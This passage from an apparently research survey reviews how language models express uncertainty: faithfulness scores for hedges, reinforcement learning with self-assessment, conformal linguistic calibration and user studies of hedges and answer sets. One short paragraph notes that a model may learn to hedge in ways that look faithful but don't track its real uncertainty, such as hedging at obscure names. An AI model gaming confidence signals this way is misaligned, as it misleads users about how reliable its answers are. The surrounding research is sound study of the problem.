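*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on ten datasets, using a revised version of this score and a prompt designed to elicit faithful hedges. GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. If giving the same hedge with every answer earns about 0.75 on the revised score, as it does on the original, all three models scored below that baseline.

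They also trained smaller models to state a confidence for each sentence, rewarding them when that confidence matched the agreement among samples. During training, each model also estimated how faithful its own statements were. Responses with above-average faithfulness counted for more if this estimate was accurate. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning and two earlier approaches. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a prompt, while *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) adds suitable hedges to a model's own answers and fine-tunes the model on the result.

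| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with self-assessment | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The last method used only 2,000 questions from PopQA, but both models scored at least 0.81 on every dataset, including mathematics. Another language model then replaced the percentages with hedges, and the scores hardly changed. Fine-tuning on hedged answers lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 55% to 38%, but it was 57% with this method.

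A more faithful statement of certainty does not necessarily better predict whether the answer is correct. When agreement among Llama's samples was used to predict correctness, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.26 after training with self-assessment, compared with 0.20 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

A model might also use hedges consistently but in its own way, so that its "perhaps" always means 90%. Users could then learn what each hedge means. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the average agreement among samples for the sentences that contained it. For GPT-5, this average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset, but by 0.26 on other datasets.

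The order of the hedges also varied between datasets. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 when unhedged sentences counted as a category, but only 0.27 without them. The model distinguished hedged from unhedged sentences much more reliably than it distinguished "likely" from "possibly".

### Whether faithfulness is the right aim

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers should aim for faithful hedging, alongside expanding what models know. Their first reason is that a model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds correct answers, which a hedge would let the user see with a warning. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. With an AUROC of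 0.85, it still meant withholding about 28%.

Their second reason is that faithfulness is feasible, since a model needs access only to its own uncertainty and does not have to know whether an answer is true. They propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence. They call it an honest mistake when a model is wrong in every sample and says it is certain, which only more knowledge can fix.

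However, most users want to know whether an answer is right, and "I'm certain" sounds like a claim that it is. A perfectly faithful model would express complete certainty about every error it repeats in all samples. Post-trained models' answer frequencies are often miscalibrated, so answers given a faithful "80%" may be right far less than 80% of the time. A system can avoid this misunderstanding by reporting how many of its attempts gave the same answer, or by checking on labelled questions how often answers at each confidence level are right.

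Yona and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may learn to hedge in ways that look faithful but don't reflect its actual uncertainty, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name.

### Making the answer less specific

People who are unsure of a date often give only the year. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) presents a method based on this habit. The method rewrites a doubtful claim in vaguer terms, whereas conformal factuality deletes it.

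Suppose a model answers the question about the Titanic 100 times. It gives 14 April 1912 in 45 answers, 15 April in 35, 10 April in 12, and other years in the remaining eight. The method starts with the most common answer and adds others until the group contains at least λ of the 100 answers. A language model then writes a claim that fits the answers in the group and excludes the rest. At λ = 80, the claim might be "in mid-April 1912", at λ = 90 "in April 1912", and at λ = 100 "in the early 20th century".

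The method adds the answers closest in meaning first, even if others are more frequent, because similar answers are easier to describe together. Learn Then Test sets λ using labelled questions. Conformal risk control would be unsuitable because the language model sometimes writes a claim for a larger group that is no vaguer than its claim for a smaller one.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3 8B on SimpleQA and on 4,289 Google searches from Natural Questions. Accuracy rose as the answers became vaguer, and on held-out questions it stayed within the guaranteed range. On SimpleQA, the error limits ran from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest guarantee allowed more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers report that the small model became more accurate than GPT-4o, which gets 38% of these questions right. The comparison favours Llama, because its vague answers could count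 as right while GPT-4o had to give specific ones.

They then used about 3,800 of these rewritten claims to train a model that rewrites claims directly. It made biographies more accurate without any training on biographies, but the guarantee does not cover this use. For a man named Miguel Díaz, the model shortened "born on May 8, 1994" to the year when it had to be somewhat confident. At the next level of confidence, it wrote that his birthday was not a typical or common one, which is probably true but uninformative. The model left the founding date of the United States unchanged at all three levels.

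A reader also cannot tell why an answer is vague. A system that answers "in April 1912" may have left out the day because it had low confidence in the date or because the day seemed unimportant.

### How people read hedges and percentages

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations opened with a hedge that matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

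The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. People may have overestimated the accuracy of these answers partly because they were used to more reliable ones.

Hedges need to be accurate to help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in a user experiment. When exactly the wrong outputs were hedged, people accepted 34% of them, compared with 59% without hedges, and acceptance of right outputs hardly changed. When the system used its own uncertainty to place the hedges, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the errors it hedged fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the right outputs it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. None of the differences with the system's own hedges was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that those hedges helped.

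Words are also imprecise. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 language models to put numbers on 11 expressions and found the widest variation for "possible", which people also interpret in different ways. A prompt in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) assigns 68% to "probable", 69% to "probably" and 71% to "likely", differences that no reader could recover from the words.

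Percentages avoid this ambiguity but can suggest too much precision. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that users may trust an exact number too much even if it is well calibrated on average.

### How people use answer sets

The best evidence on prediction sets comes from classification. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomized trial with three tasks: naming objects in photographs, identifying the emotion in online comments and classifying names in sentences. Participants got no help, the model's top three labels, or a conformal set. The researchers calibrated both kinds of set to the same coverage and told participants the coverage level.

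On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three labels. The conformal sets contained 1.7 to 2.5 labels on average, so part of the benefit may come from having fewer options rather than from larger sets signaling more doubt. People were not always faster with the sets than without help. The trial used lists of 10 or 20 labels, and comparing several paragraphs of free text is harder.

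*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory does not determine how a person should best use a conformal set. A person given a calibrated probability can act only when it exceeds a threshold, such as 75%, as under Kalai and colleagues' scoring. A set of two answers with 90% coverage does not show whether the first answer passes that threshold, because its probability may be 85% or 45%. Adding a calibrated probability for each answer can make the set more useful.
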